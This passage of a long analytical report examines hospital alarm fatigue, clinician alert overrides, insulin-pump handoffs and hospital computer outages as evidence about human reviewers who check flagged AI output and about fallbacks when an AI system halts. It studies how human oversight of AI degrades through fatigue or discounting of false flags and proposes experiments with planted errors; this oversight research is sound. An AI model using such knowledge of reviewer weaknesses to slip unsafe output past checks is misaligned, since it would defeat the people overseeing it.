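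Joshi and colleagues did not test whether the number of alarms affected the response, but they reported figures for individual infants. The infant with the fewest alarms had 75 in 126 hours, and a nurse arrived within 90 seconds for 8% of them. Another infant had 1,284 in 239 hours, and a nurse arrived that quickly for 16%. Ten infants with different illnesses can't establish a trend, but these figures suggest that the response did not depend mainly on the number of alarms.

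### Eighteen alarms or eleven

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by controlling the alarms. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018) put ten nurses and twenty nursing assistants in a simulated ward with three mannequins, one attached to a monitor. Half the participants worked with the monitor's default settings, which produced 18 alarms, and the other half with settings adjusted to the patient, which produced 11. Everyone also had other jobs, such as phoning the pharmacy and giving pain medicine.

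The group with 11 alarms dealt with 86.7% of them, compared with 68.9% for the group with 18. The group with 18 alarms also made more errors and rated their workload higher, at 57.6 on a standard index compared with 52.4. Participants who perceived a higher workload dealt with fewer alarms. Shanmugham and colleagues conclude that removing nonessential alarms helps staff address the rest.

The difference in response rates may come mostly from the mix of alarms, however, rather than from a change in behavior. Both groups had the same eight alarms that needed action, but the adjusted settings cut the number that didn't from ten to three. If people in both groups had answered all eight important alarms and half of the others, the first group would have answered 13 of 18 on average, or 72%, and the second 9.5 of 11, or 86%. Those figures are close to the real ones, even though both groups behave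 the same way in this example. The overall percentages don't show how many of the eight important alarms each group answered, which is the result that would matter. The lower error rate is better evidence of a real benefit.

### Warnings on a prescriber's screen

The same problem affects research on the warnings that software shows to clinicians as they prescribe. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a range of 49% to 96% for the share of these warnings that clinicians override. It also cites a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts. The rate would have fallen by the same amount if the hospital had removed half of all its alerts, pharmacists had always overridden the removed ones, and they had treated the rest as before.

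Ancker and colleagues tried to find out what drives overrides by separating three things that often go together: clinicians' workload, the number of alerts per visit, and how many of those alerts the clinicians had seen before. They used three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of New York health centres. The records covered 430,803 visits, 326,203 warnings about drug interactions and allergies, and nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines.

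The number of patients clinicians saw made no detectable difference to how often they accepted reminders. But with each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year, and acceptance also fell 10% with each five-percentage-point rise in that share. Once a clinician had overridden a drug warning, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for that patient.

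A 30% drop in the acceptance rate could reflect fatigue, or it could mean that clinicians have time for only so many reminders. A clinician who accepts 20% of three reminders per visit acts on an average of 0.6. With four reminders and a rate 30% lower, or 14%, the average is 0.56, which is nearly the same.

If people got used to alerts, acceptance of a new reminder should have started high and then fallen. Ancker and colleagues could follow six new reminders for long enough to check, and only one, for flu vaccines, showed that pattern. By late in the season, many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. But in a trial by other researchers, responses to alerts asking doctors to recruit patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

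This was an observational comparison between clinicians, and some of its results are hard to explain. Clinicians who received more drug warnings accepted more reminders, possibly because their patients took more medicines. Nobody checked which overrides were mistakes. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug warnings to begin with, so that figure had little room to fall. Nurse practitioners were over four times as likely as doctors to accept those warnings, which Ancker and colleagues think may reflect less training in pharmacology. If so, many doctors were overriding warnings because they believed, sometimes correctly, that they knew better.

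### Alerts from AI

AI can make alerts more accurate, but it has also produced some poor ones. A well-known example is a model that the records company Epic supplied to hundreds of American hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. At the alert threshold tested, the model would have flagged 18% of all patients and still missed two-thirds of those who developed sepsis.

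About 12% of the flags were correct, which is close to the 15% in the message-service example. But sepsis occurred in 7% of stays, so a flag less than doubled a patient's apparent risk, whereas a flag at the message service raised the risk from 1% to 15%. A hospital that looked only at positive predictive value would rate the two safeguards about equally, although a doctor would have far better reason to ignore the sepsis flags.

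Epic overhauled the model in 2022. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it, according to *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (Ross, 2022, STAT). The 2021 figures describe the old version, but they are still a good reason to measure an alert's accuracy where people will have to answer it.

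More recent evidence comes from *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review of wearable devices that track patients' vital signs and alert staff to changes. It found 48 studies that examined the alerts. The effects were mainly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in four. The alerts more often gave staff extra work and interruptions than clear guidance. Some staff ignored alarms, including ones that could have signalled that a patient was getting worse, and in some places staff deliberately turned the alarms off. The devices can check a patient continuously, where a nurse might have done so every few hours, but the hospital may have no more nurses to follow up the alerts.

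### Pumps that hand control back

Early automated insulin pumps are the closest medical parallel to pause-and-defer, because their safeguards stopped the automation and returned control to a person. The MiniMed 670G, approved in the United States in 2016, was the first commercial pump to adjust a patient's background insulin automatically, using readings from a glucose sensor. If the readings were missing or doubtful, or if the pump had been delivering its maximum or minimum dose for too long, it prompted the user to step in, often with a finger-prick blood test. If that didn't resolve the problem, the pump gave insulin at a fixed, cautious rate for up to 90 minutes and then returned to manual control.

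In *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, Lal, Basina and colleagues (2019) followed 79 patients who started on the pump. At least 22 had stopped using automatic mode within three months, and 26, or a third, were not using it after a year. Sixteen of those 26 blamed sensor problems. Patients who spent more time in automatic mode had better blood-sugar control, so those who stopped using it may have lost a benefit. But people who manage their diabetes carefully may also be more willing to put up with the alarms.

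Users of later pumps have less to do. Control-IQ, a rival system, works with a sensor that needs no routine finger-prick tests. When it loses the sensor's signal, it returns to the user's programmed insulin rate, then resumes automatic control on its own once the signal is back. Breton and Kovatchev (2021), in *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, found that the typical user kept the automation running 94% of the time. Their data came from more than 9,000 people who had used the system for a year. This excludes anyone who quit early, which makes Control-IQ look better than it should in a comparison with the 670G.

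Pump patients who are tired of being handed the work can turn the automation off. Studies of alarm response can miss this effect, since a nurse who is tired of alarms usually can't get rid of the monitor. Claude Code's users could instead turn off the permission requests and keep the automation.

### What hospitals gained by cutting alarms

If a high volume of alarms slows responses, reducing the volume should speed them up. Hospitals have managed to reduce it. Paine and colleagues describe a children's ward that went from 180 alarms per patient per day to 40, and a cardiac unit that cut audible alarms by 89%. Both used several measures at once, such as wider limits, short delays before an alarm sounds, and fresh electrodes every day.

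Fewer studies have checked what happened to patients. In one randomized trial in a recovery room, staff set monitors to sound when a patient's blood oxygen fell below 85% instead of the usual 90%. The lower setting produced 61% fewer alarms. But 6% of patients had a genuine spell of low oxygen lasting more than a minute, compared with 2% under the usual setting, so some of the removed alarms had evidently been useful.

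Another hospital had better results after it began monitoring every patient on a ward continuously, with wide alarm limits and delays that kept alarms to about four per patient per day. Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care roughly halved. Because the hospital introduced the monitoring and these alarm settings together, it's impossible to tell how much the low number of alarms contributed.

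The largest recent trial tested bed and chair alarms, which alert staff when a patient at risk of falling starts to get up. Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, randomly assigned 18 Melbourne wards to cut back on these alarms or stop using them. They had decided beforehand to accept up to two extra falls per 1,000 patient-days in exchange for savings in money, time and sleep. On the wards that cut back, the best estimate was 0.22 extra falls, and the upper limit of uncertainty was just within the accepted two. On the wards told to stop altogether, the estimate was 0.90 with an upper limit of 3.68, so a harmful increase was still possible. Patients there slept better. Wards often missed their targets, which makes both comparisons harder to interpret. The trial also measured falls rather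 than how quickly staff responded to the remaining alarms.

*Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviews nine studies from 2021 to 2025, which rarely measured patients' outcomes directly. Tailoring alarm limits to each patient cut non-actionable alarms by up to 43% in one study, but the total number of alarms rose in another. Klopfenstein and colleagues say it is unknown whether reducing non-actionable alarms relieves fatigue or improves the response.

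Adjusting the settings also takes skill. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* (Sowan, Staggers and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which 30 intensive care nurses attempted 40 common tasks on a monitor they used at work. Only half could troubleshoot a false heart-rhythm alarm.

Some of the clearest improvements in response came from making important alarms easier to recognize. Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center describes a study at three hospitals where alerts sent to nurses' devices had sounded much alike. The researchers gave emergencies a distinctive tone and a spoken message, and tried to remove redundant alarms. They compared 14 months before the change with 25 months after it. Emergency alarms for cardiac arrest ran for less time at all three hospitals, and AONL's *Alarm customization improves nurse response times* reports that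 nurses' response times improved by 15% to 59%. Because the researchers changed both the sound and the number of alarms, the study can't separate the two effects, and its before-and-after design can't rule out other causes.

In a small experiment reported in *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events*, 16 nurses worked in a simulated 20-bed unit where only 10% of the 60 alarms over three hours mattered. Each nurse worked both with and without a wearable device that helped them judge which alarms to answer first. With the device, they were quicker to reach the patients who needed them, even though it didn't filter out any alarms.

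### Tired, or rightly sceptical?

Two explanations could account for most of these results. People may tire, so each alert leaves them with less attention for the next. Or they may discount alerts, learning how often they are right and giving them about as much effort as they seem to deserve. Turan's simulated reviewer is based on the first explanation, since it tires whether or not the alerts are right.

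Discounting flags can be sensible. Suppose again that a wrong reply at the message service is as bad as losing 100 minutes of a reviewer's time. A six-minute check is then worthwhile only when a flag has more than a 6% chance of being right. A reviewer should check every flag from a safeguard that is right 15% of the time, but could reasonably skip flags from one that is right 1.8% of the time. If a wrong reply could kill someone, the harm would be so much greater that even the second safeguard's flags would be worth checking.

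People don't always discount alerts sensibly, though. Ancker and colleagues mention probability matching, a habit of responding to a signal about as often as it is correct. If 15% of a safeguard's flags were correct, a reviewer with this habit would check about one flag in seven. Unless they could tell correct flags from false ones, they would miss roughly 85% of the unsafe replies that the safeguard had caught.

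On balance, the hospital evidence fits discounting somewhat better. Nurses in Philadelphia reached actionable alarms within a minute, and nurses in the Dutch unit responded differently to different kinds of alarm. In Ancker's study, repetition mattered but the amount of work didn't. One hospital worker interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* thought the alerts were so poor that nobody relied on them, "so there's no fatigue involved". One of the 15 Taiwanese intensive care nurses in Lu, Kuo and colleagues (2024), *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management*, described ignoring an alarm that rang too often, then resetting its limits and taking it seriously if it still went off.

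The slower responses late in a shift support tiredness as an explanation, and so does Voepel-Lewis's finding that the total number of alarms mattered while the number of false ones didn't. Alarms can also harm nurses without slowing them down. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a 2026 review, cites research in which at least three-quarters of intensive care nurses reported stress and disturbed sleep related to alarms.

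The results of Anthropic's test of coding permissions fit either explanation, because the testers who let more dangerous commands through late in a session had also seen about 50 harmless requests by then.

If reviewers are tired, a service should give them breaks, shorter sessions and fewer cases overall, even if that means dropping some valid flags. If they are discounting flags because many are wrong, neither rest nor removing flags at random will help. The service would need a safeguard that raises fewer false alarms, or a way to show which flags are most likely to be right.

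Reviewers of AI output may find it harder than nurses do to judge which alerts to discount. A nurse knows the patient, recognizes the type of alarm and can often glance at the monitor. A reviewer whose screen shows only "low confidence" for every deferred message has much less information, and so may neglect valid flags along with false alarms.

Discounting also works badly when conditions change. Suppose a fault at the message service makes 10% of the AI's replies unsafe instead of 1%. By the formula above, two flags in three are now correct. Reviewers who have spent a year learning that six in seven are false will keep discounting them until they notice the change, even though the service needs reviewers most during such a fault.

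### An experiment that could tell them apart

Hospitals already have a way to measure how staff respond to an alert that is clearly important. *Protocol for a New Method to Measure Physiologic Monitor Alarm Responsiveness* (2020) describes sending a simulated critical alarm, which appears to come from a real patient, to a nurse's mobile device while discreet observers time the response. Because the alarm is plainly critical, a slow response can't be explained by the nurse correctly judging it unimportant. McLoone and colleagues later ran simulations of this kind on children's wards, and AHRQ PSNet's *Observing sources of system resilience using in situ alarm simulations* (2023) reports that backup notifications and teamwork were among the things that helped staff respond, which timing only the first nurse to get the alarm would have missed.

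The message service could combine this method with random assignment. Each shift, it would give a reviewer either three or nine deferred cases an hour, and either 10% or 50% of those cases would contain a real fault. Even nine cases take only 54 minutes, so lack of time would not explain a poor result. The service would also plant one AI reply with an unmistakable and dangerous error in every shift and record whether the reviewer caught it. The system would hold back that reply so that it could not reach a patient.

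| Comparison | If reviewers tire | If reviewers discount |
|---|---|---|
| Nine cases an hour instead of three, equally accurate | They catch fewer planted errors | Little change |
| 10% of cases faulty instead of 50%, same number | Little change | They catch fewer |
| After a proper break | They recover | Little change |
| After learning that the safeguard has become more accurate | Little change | They recover |

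Both explanations could be partly true, in which case the experiment would show how much each contributes. Distinguishing a 90% catch rate from an 80% one takes about 200 planted cases in each of the four groups, or 800 in all. Ten reviewers would finish these in 80 working days. The service would need more planted cases if a few careless reviewers accounted for most of the misses, because repeated tests of the same person add less information than tests of different people.

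## Can hospitals carry the load when their computers are down?

When a hospital's computers fail, staff can carry the work by processing the same prescriptions, tests and admissions by hand, or shed it by diverting ambulances, cancelling operations and postponing tests. Many hospitals do some of both. A hospital may report afterwards that its fallback worked whether it carried the work or shed it. An organization planning for an AI halt needs to know which it did, because shedding helps only if the work can wait or somebody else can take it.

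### Prescriptions on foot

On a normal day, a doctor enters a prescription on a screen, and the nurse and the pharmacist can see it at once. When the computers are down, the doctor fills in a paper form and someone walks it to the pharmacy. The pharmacist has to decipher it, perhaps without a list of the patient's other medicines. For a blood test, a nurse labels the tube and writes the request by hand, and the laboratory phones the result to the ward or sends it with a runner.

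Many hospitals keep a read-only copy of their records, so staff can look up a patient's history but can't add to it. When the computers are working again, someone has to type in everything that happened in the meantime, or the next doctor won't know which doses the patient has had.

The delay comes from carrying paper, waiting for someone free to carry it, and finding out whether it arrived, while giving the medicine takes no longer than usual. Some information also gets lost. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* reports that details went missing from paper prescriptions at Severance Hospital in Seoul, and that more could be lost when staff typed the prescriptions into the computer afterwards.

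Paper procedures usually depend on working telephones, which may fail at the same time as the computers. During the April 2025 power cut in Spain and Portugal, many Portuguese hospitals went back to paper while mobile, landline and internet services were also down. Some also lost internal paging, according to *When the lights went out*, an analysis of the blackout's effects on Portugal's health service.

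Laboratory work seems especially vulnerable. Larsen and colleagues (2018) searched 80,381 American safety reports and found 76 that explicitly described a safety event during a downtime. Nearly half of those concerned laboratory tests. In about 46% of the 76, the hospital had no downtime procedure or staff did not follow it, so having a procedure does not guarantee that staff will use it. These figures can't show how often downtimes cause harm, because staff file a report only when they notice a problem and have time to write it up.

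Hospitals need these procedures fairly often. Sittig, Gonzalez and Singh (2014), in *Contingency planning for electronic health record-based care continuity*, surveyed large American health systems and found that most had only partly implemented a comprehensive plan. Nearly all (96%) had had an unplanned downtime in the previous three years, and 70% had had one longer than eight hours, according to *EHR failures can be dangerous without having a contingency plan*. In most of these organizations, a unit that kept exactly eight hours' worth of paper forms, the minimum ONC recommends, would have run out at least once. Three organizations reported that a downtime had injured patients. The survey is more than a decade old, and smaller hospitals may have had a different experience.

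### A quiet night in Seoul

The shortest outage that researchers have described in detail was also the best prepared for. Severance Hospital replaced its servers at 2 a.m. on a Sunday in August 2023, when it expected the fewest operations and emergency patients. At the time, it had 1,936 inpatients, 32 people in the emergency room and four emergency operations under way.

Clinicians could read records on a backup server and prescribe through a temporary tool that the hospital had built in Microsoft Teams, its messaging software. The tool looked much like the normal system and sent each order to the right department. Staff had received guides and training, and had practised using the tool beforehand.

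Over 90 minutes, staff placed 22 orders for medicines, laboratory tests and other examinations. An order took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds from the doctor's entry to completion, including about eight minutes before a nurse confirmed it. The hospital's team judged that this did not seriously hinder care. But they gave no comparable time for an ordinary night or for paper orders, so nobody can tell how much the downtime slowed the work. Twenty-two orders is also a very light load for a hospital of that size, and the same tool might have struggled during a busy weekday.

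A later survey suggests that staff would have found working on paper harder. Of the 93 people who replied, only 34 had ever written or carried out a prescription by hand. Eleven thought they could always do it, 74 thought they could with guidelines, and eight thought they couldn't at all. Two-thirds of those invited did not reply.

### Eight hours in a London intensive care unit

In an unplanned outage, staff also have to decide when to switch, a difficulty that Seoul didn't face. *Lessons learnt implementing a business continuity plan in critical care* (Lalmahomed, West and colleagues, 2019) describes eight hours without the clinical computer system in a large intensive care unit at King's College Hospital in London. Under the unit's plan, staff could open an offline copy of each patient's chart from any computer on the network, or print it from designated backup machines if the whole network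 failed.

The plan kept the service going, but two problems delayed the move to paper. Because the network failed only in places, staff took longer to work out whether the fault lay in the network or the main server, and they couldn't fully rely on the offline charts. The day shift then handed over to the night shift during the outage, and key information about patients and events was lost. Lalmahomed and colleagues think the approaching handover should have prompted an earlier switch to paper. Transferring prescriptions was slow and error-prone, and it tied up the informatics team.

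The hospital had tested the plan end to end before the outage, but the test missed many of these problems. The account is based on staff debriefings and includes no counts of delayed treatments or mistakes. It is still useful on timing, because a plan to "switch to paper if the system fails" doesn't specify how long staff should wait for the system to come back.

### Four days at three emergency departments

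A Swedish study offers a better comparison. In *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown*, Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms (2019) had planned to measure how a 44-hour software update affected three emergency departments in one county. The new version needed more server capacity than the county had, and the departments had 96 hours of downtime. Clinical staff had suggested a full-scale test beforehand, but the organization rejected it, mainly for lack of resources.

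All three departments recorded vital signs and urgent prescriptions on paper, as they normally did. They differed in how they tracked which patients were in the department, how sick they were and what was supposed to happen next.

| | Linköping | Norrköping | Motala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency beds | 38 | 29 | 15 |
| Substitute for the computer's patient list | Separate digital list | None | Whiteboard |
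| Extra staff | A doctor, a nurse and an enrolled nurse | One doctor in the daytime | One doctor for triage in the daytime |
| Median stay, normally | 3 h 56 min | 3 h 34 min | 2 h 47 min |
| Median stay, downtime | 4 h 15 min | 4 h 50 min | 2 h 51 min |
| Staff ratings showing high workload, normally | 28.5% | Not collected | 22.9% |
| Staff ratings showing high workload, downtime | 38.4% | Not collected | 41.0% |

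Patients arrived at about the usual rate, and the departments admitted about the usual share of them. The staff therefore handled the work, but their workload was heavier and, in the two larger departments, patients stayed longer. Norrköping has no workload figures because the breakdown left it without the resources to collect them.

Wretborn and colleagues suspect that Norrköping did worst because it had no patient list. This is plausible because the other two departments had a substitute for the list, and their patients' stays grew by 19 minutes or less. But Linköping also had the most extra staff, and Motala's department is small enough for people to see most of it at a glance. Three departments are too few to separate these causes.

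One of the study's more alarming results may be partly a recording problem. In Norrköping, the average number of patients per bed rose from 0.71 to 1.59, which means about 46 patients in 29 beds. Yet only 409 patients came in 96 hours, or 4.3 an hour. For 46 to be present on average, each would have had to stay

46 / 4.3 ≈ 11 hours,

which is more than twice the median stay. A few very long stays could have pulled the average up. Busy staff may also have written down departures late, and Wretborn and colleagues acknowledge that paper and electronic records may have captured times differently.

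These departments had an advantage because they had known about the planned update for more than a month and had just been using their backup routines when the unplanned part began. The study did not measure mistakes or what happened to patients later.

Operations also seem to take longer. The review *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use* cites a comparison in which patients exposed to a downtime spent 10% longer in the operating room and 4% longer in hospital afterwards. At that rate, a two-hour operation would take an extra 12 minutes, and a surgical team that normally does four a day would finish about 48 minutes late or have to drop one.

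### Three weeks without electronic pathology

In 2016, a laboratory computer system used by two neighbouring large English teaching hospitals failed for three weeks. One of the hospitals ran the laboratory service, which normally handled about 2,000 samples a day. Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues (2021), in *What are the implications for patient safety and experience…?*, interviewed 16 staff and board members at the other hospital two to five months after the failure.

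The laboratory went back to paper and couldn't keep up. Pathology had relied on computers for 30 years, and the work was so specialized that the hospital could find few extra people to do it. Managers at first underestimated how long the outage would last, and they had no hospital-wide crisis plan. They told clinicians to request only urgent tests and gave priority to places such as the emergency department, where a late result could endanger a patient. Extra staff for the wards arrived late but helped a great deal.

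Surgeons used a flow chart to decide which operations could proceed. The hospital cancelled planned operations, and any that required a blood transfusion, unless the patient's life was at risk. On the remaining lists, surgeons operated first on patients who wouldn't need blood, which gave staff time to find blood for the others. For some emergency patients, they made do with earlier results or readings from a blood-gas machine.

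An internal review concluded that the outage had harmed nobody, but it relied on incidents staff had reported, and the interviews suggest those reports were incomplete. A consultant pathologist described a patient who received unnecessary treatment because the usual computer checks on samples were missing. Junior doctors thought some patients had received intravenous fluids they didn't need, because no one could see whether an abnormal kidney result was usual for that patient. Both errors are easy to overlook because the patient gets treated and seems fine.

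Senior and junior doctors disagreed about how much the missing tests mattered. Many consultants, who had trained before doctors ordered large batteries of tests, were unworried, and one surgeon welcomed a return to "clinical intuition and common sense". The junior doctors replied that some consultants were much less confident. Consultants also have the authority to decide that a patient doesn't need a test, while a junior doctor who skips one may expect to be blamed if something goes wrong.

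Some Romanian doctors said they coped with a ransomware attack that disrupted about a hundred hospitals in February 2024 because they had worked on paper recently enough to remember how. By contrast, Health Data Management's *Most doctors say patient health, safety jeopardized by EHR outages* reports concern that American clinicians have less experience of falling back on older methods. It describes a survey by a social network for doctors, in which more than half of the American doctors said an outage had put their patients' health or safety at risk. All of this is testimony, and doctors may misjudge their own performance. If the Romanian doctors are right, their advantage will shrink each year as colleagues who have never used paper replace those who have.

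### Fewer patients and more deaths

Cyberattacks cause much longer outages than most technical faults. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, puts the average downtime after a successful attack on a hospital at more than 24 days.

Neprash and colleagues (2023) have probably done the most to measure how such attacks affect patients. They matched a database of ransomware attacks on American hospitals with claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. In the first week of an attack, hospitals treated 17% to 25% fewer patients. Among Medicare patients already in the hospital when the attack began, deaths rose from about three in 100 to about four in 100.

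Studying patients who were already in the hospital when the computers failed makes the comparison of death rates fairer. An attacked hospital sends many new patients elsewhere, so those it admits during the attack may be healthier or sicker than usual, while the patients already there had arrived under ordinary conditions. Slow discharges could still increase the number of patients who die in the hospital rather than somewhere else. Even so, the study suggests that staff gave worse care when working by hand, although they had fewer new patients to look after.

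*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* found no rise in deaths from the 2017 attack, which hit many British hospitals. It also found that emergency attendances and admissions fell at the infected hospitals, and that five hospitals had to divert emergency patients. The study calls mortality a crude measure of harm. If a hospital diverts its most urgent patients, any who die because of the longer journey will not appear in that hospital's figures. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* reports almost 20,000 cancelled appointments, and a missed appointment could take months to harm someone.

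The CrowdStrike failure affected more hospitals at once but was usually shorter. A faulty update to security software crashed computers around the world, and technicians had to repair each one in person. For *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, researchers repeatedly checked from outside whether hospitals' internet-connected systems responded. They detected disruption at 34% of the 2,232 American hospitals they had data on. About 58% of the hospital services whose recovery they timed were back within six hours, while 8% took more than two days.

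The researchers then tried to identify 1,098 disrupted services. They linked 239 directly to patient care, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring babies before birth. More than half of the 1,098 were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify. This method shows which computers stopped responding, but not whether a ward treated fewer patients or staff had another way to do the work. Some large academic hospitals reportedly cancelled planned operations, so even a fairly short outage can lead a hospital to cut back on care.

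### Where the ambulances go

When a hospital turns patients away, other hospitals have to treat them. Dameff and colleagues (2023) studied two San Diego emergency departments whose own computers worked normally while neighbouring hospitals suffered a month-long ransomware attack in 2021. They compared four weeks during the attack with the four weeks before it.

| | Before the attack | During the attack |
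|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits per day | 218 | 251 |
| Ambulance arrivals in four weeks | 1,741 | 2,354 |
| Median time in the waiting room | 21 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Patients who left without seeing a clinician | 158 | 360 |

In the four weeks after the attack, visits fell only to about 239 a day, so some of the increase may have come from an existing upward trend. The study covers one city and one attack, but the large jump in ambulance arrivals is what one would expect if crews were avoiding the attacked hospitals.

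Something similar is happening at Monadnock Community Hospital, a small hospital in Peterborough, New Hampshire. It detected network disruption on the afternoon of 8 November 2026. Two days later it had no phones or internet, could not accept incoming patients and had cancelled outpatient laboratory and radiology appointments (McLaughlin, 2026, *Monadnock Community Hospital faces second day of phone and internet outages*). The phones were working again by 16 November, but staff were still following downtime procedures, and planned operations and outpatient appointments remained cancelled (McLaughlin, *Monadnock Community Hospital restores phone network; other systems stay down*).

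The hospital had hoped to fix the problem by 30 November. On 2 December, McLaughlin's *Monadnock Community Hospital continues fight to restore systems* reported that the hospital had missed that date. It had restored several smaller internal programs but could not say when the rest would be working again.

Ambulances have been diverted from Monadnock hospital since 9 November. By 3 December, neighbouring Cheshire Medical Center was asking crews to take noncritical patients to other hospitals when it was safe to do so, according to EMS1's *Cyber incident puts N.H. hospital on diversion, stresses another* (2026). Monadnock's diversion has contributed to Cheshire's request, and NHPR's *As Monadnock hospital grapples with ambulance diversion, Cheshire Medical feels the strain* (2026) also connects the two.

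### What "the fallback worked" can mean

None of the shorter outages below led to reported diversions or cancellations, but the longer ones all did.

| Outage | Length | Work that staff carried | Work that hospitals shed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, planned | 90 minutes | 22 orders | None reported, at a quiet hour |
| London intensive care | 8 hours | Care of the unit's patients | None reported |
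| Swedish emergency departments | 96 hours | The usual arrivals and admissions | None reported |
| English pathology | 3 weeks | Urgent tests | Routine tests and planned operations |
| San Diego ransomware | About a month | Not measured | Ambulances, judging by the neighbours' arrivals |
| Monadnock | Nearly 4 weeks so far | Not published | Ambulances, some planned operations, outpatient appointments |

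These cases differ in more than length. The longest outages include two cyberattacks or suspected attacks, which can disable phones and laboratory systems as well as records. WannaCry and CrowdStrike also led to cancellations within days. Researchers study the outages that interest them, so this table can't be used to calculate a percentage of all downtimes. Still, when a hospital says it coped with a long outage, the table gives good reason to ask how many patients the hospital was treating at the time.

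Suppose an emergency department normally sees 100 patients a day. During an outage, it treats 70, diverts 20 and persuades 10 to come back later. It can truthfully report that every patient it treated received safe care, but its staff have only shown that they can handle 70% of the usual number. A plan that assumes they can handle 100% would fail the first time the neighbouring hospital was too full to take diverted patients.

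Hospitals also have to catch up on postponed work. A hospital that postpones ten planned operations a day for three working weeks has 150 to catch up on. If it can fit in two extra a day afterwards, catching up takes 75 working days, or 15 weeks. The last of those patients will therefore be affected for much longer than the outage the hospital records.

Shedding work can be reasonable. If the English consultants were right that many routine blood tests add little, dropping them was a sensible way to free the laboratory for urgent ones. But doing it well takes preparation. The surgeons needed a flow chart, a reliable list of patients and people senior enough to cancel an operation, and a hospital without those might shed the wrong work.

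### If only the AI stops

After an AI halt, records and phones would usually still work, so staff at the imaginary message service would avoid most of the paperwork. They would lose the AI's sorting and drafting, and two of the hospital cases suggest what effects that loss could have.

Norrköping's staff lost the list that showed who was waiting and how sick they were. They could still examine and treat patients, but their patients' stays grew the most. If the lost list was the reason, a service that loses its means of sorting patients may slow down badly even when every individual record is still available.

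The English pathology outage is closer still to an AI halt because the hospital mostly kept working but lost one highly automated function that few people could perform by hand. Asking ward staff to help did not give the laboratory more specialists, so the laboratory cut demand for tests. The message service could also tell patients to write only about urgent problems, but a patient with a mild symptom may not know whether the symptom is urgent.

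A case from Sweden shows that even a small, partial stop needs people. Hospital technicians there install security updates on the computers that let staff watch many patients' vital signs from one place. Central monitoring and its alarms stop during each restart, so the departments have to set aside extra resources to compensate. *Operational disruption in healthcare associated with software functionality issue due to software security patching* (Jabin, 2024) analyses an update that seemed to have finished, with a green light on the technicians' screen. By the next morning, about half of the computers handled the day before showed red and needed another restart. The departments could cope with a stop they expected, but because of the green light they had no warning of this one. Jabin classifies the incident as disruptive but harmless to patients.

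The hospital studies are least reassuring about staffing. In the attacks that Neprash and colleagues studied, hospitals still treated at least three-quarters of their usual number of patients in the first week. But the message service's ten reviewers could answer only about 8% of its messages, because the AI had replaced most of the people who would have done the work. A hospital's success with paper is therefore poor evidence that such a service could handle its messages without the AI.

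The comparison fits better when AI only assists. Suppose each message already goes to a nurse, who takes two minutes to check and send the AI's draft. If the AI stops and writing a reply from scratch takes six minutes, each nurse can answer ten messages an hour instead of 30. The service can then handle a third of its usual load with the nurses already on duty. Whether it can delay or turn away the other two-thirds depends on how many of those messages are urgent.

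### The count that is missing

None of these studies measured fallback capacity directly. To do that, a hospital would have to record how much work would normally have arrived, how much staff completed by hand, how many staff hours that took, and how many mistakes a later check found. It would also need to count what it diverted and postponed. The Swedish study came closest because it measured arrivals, stays and workload, but it didn't measure errors. Neprash and colleagues measured deaths and the fall in patient numbers, but claims data can't show how many nurses were on each ward.

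An organization could collect these figures during its next planned maintenance. Suppose the message service switches off its AI for two hours and 2,400 messages arrive. Its ten reviewers answer 180, refer another 300 patients to a phone line, and leave 1,920 messages waiting. The next day, a nurse checks the 180 replies and finds a serious mistake in nine of them.

| | Planned | Measured |
|---|---|---|
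| Replies an hour | 100 | 90 |
| Replies an hour without a serious mistake | 100 | 85.5 |
| Share of all messages answered acceptably | 8.3% | 7.1% |

The reviewers performed fairly close to the plan, but the table omits the 300 patients sent to the phone line. Before calling this a success, a manager would need to find out whether those patients got through and what happened to those who gave up. In San Diego, the attacked hospitals' own records would likewise not have included the extra 202 people who walked out of neighbouring hospitals' waiting rooms.

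## Do occasional drills keep people able to take over?

A drill can teach people a procedure they have never used, keep an existing skill from fading, or expose problems in the plan. One session a year may be enough to discover that the emergency phones have no signal in the basement. It is much less likely to keep a nurse quick and accurate at a job the computer normally does, so staff may be out of practice even when the plan has been well tested.

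### From a table to a live system

The cheapest kind of drill is a discussion around a table. *Beyond the Firewall* describes one in which a 350-bed hospital loses its electronic records, telehealth service and patient portal to ransomware. The participants represent administrators, clinicians, technicians, lawyers and software suppliers. They might find that two managers each expect the other to declare the downtime. But the discussion can't show whether anybody could write a prescription by hand, because nobody has to do it.

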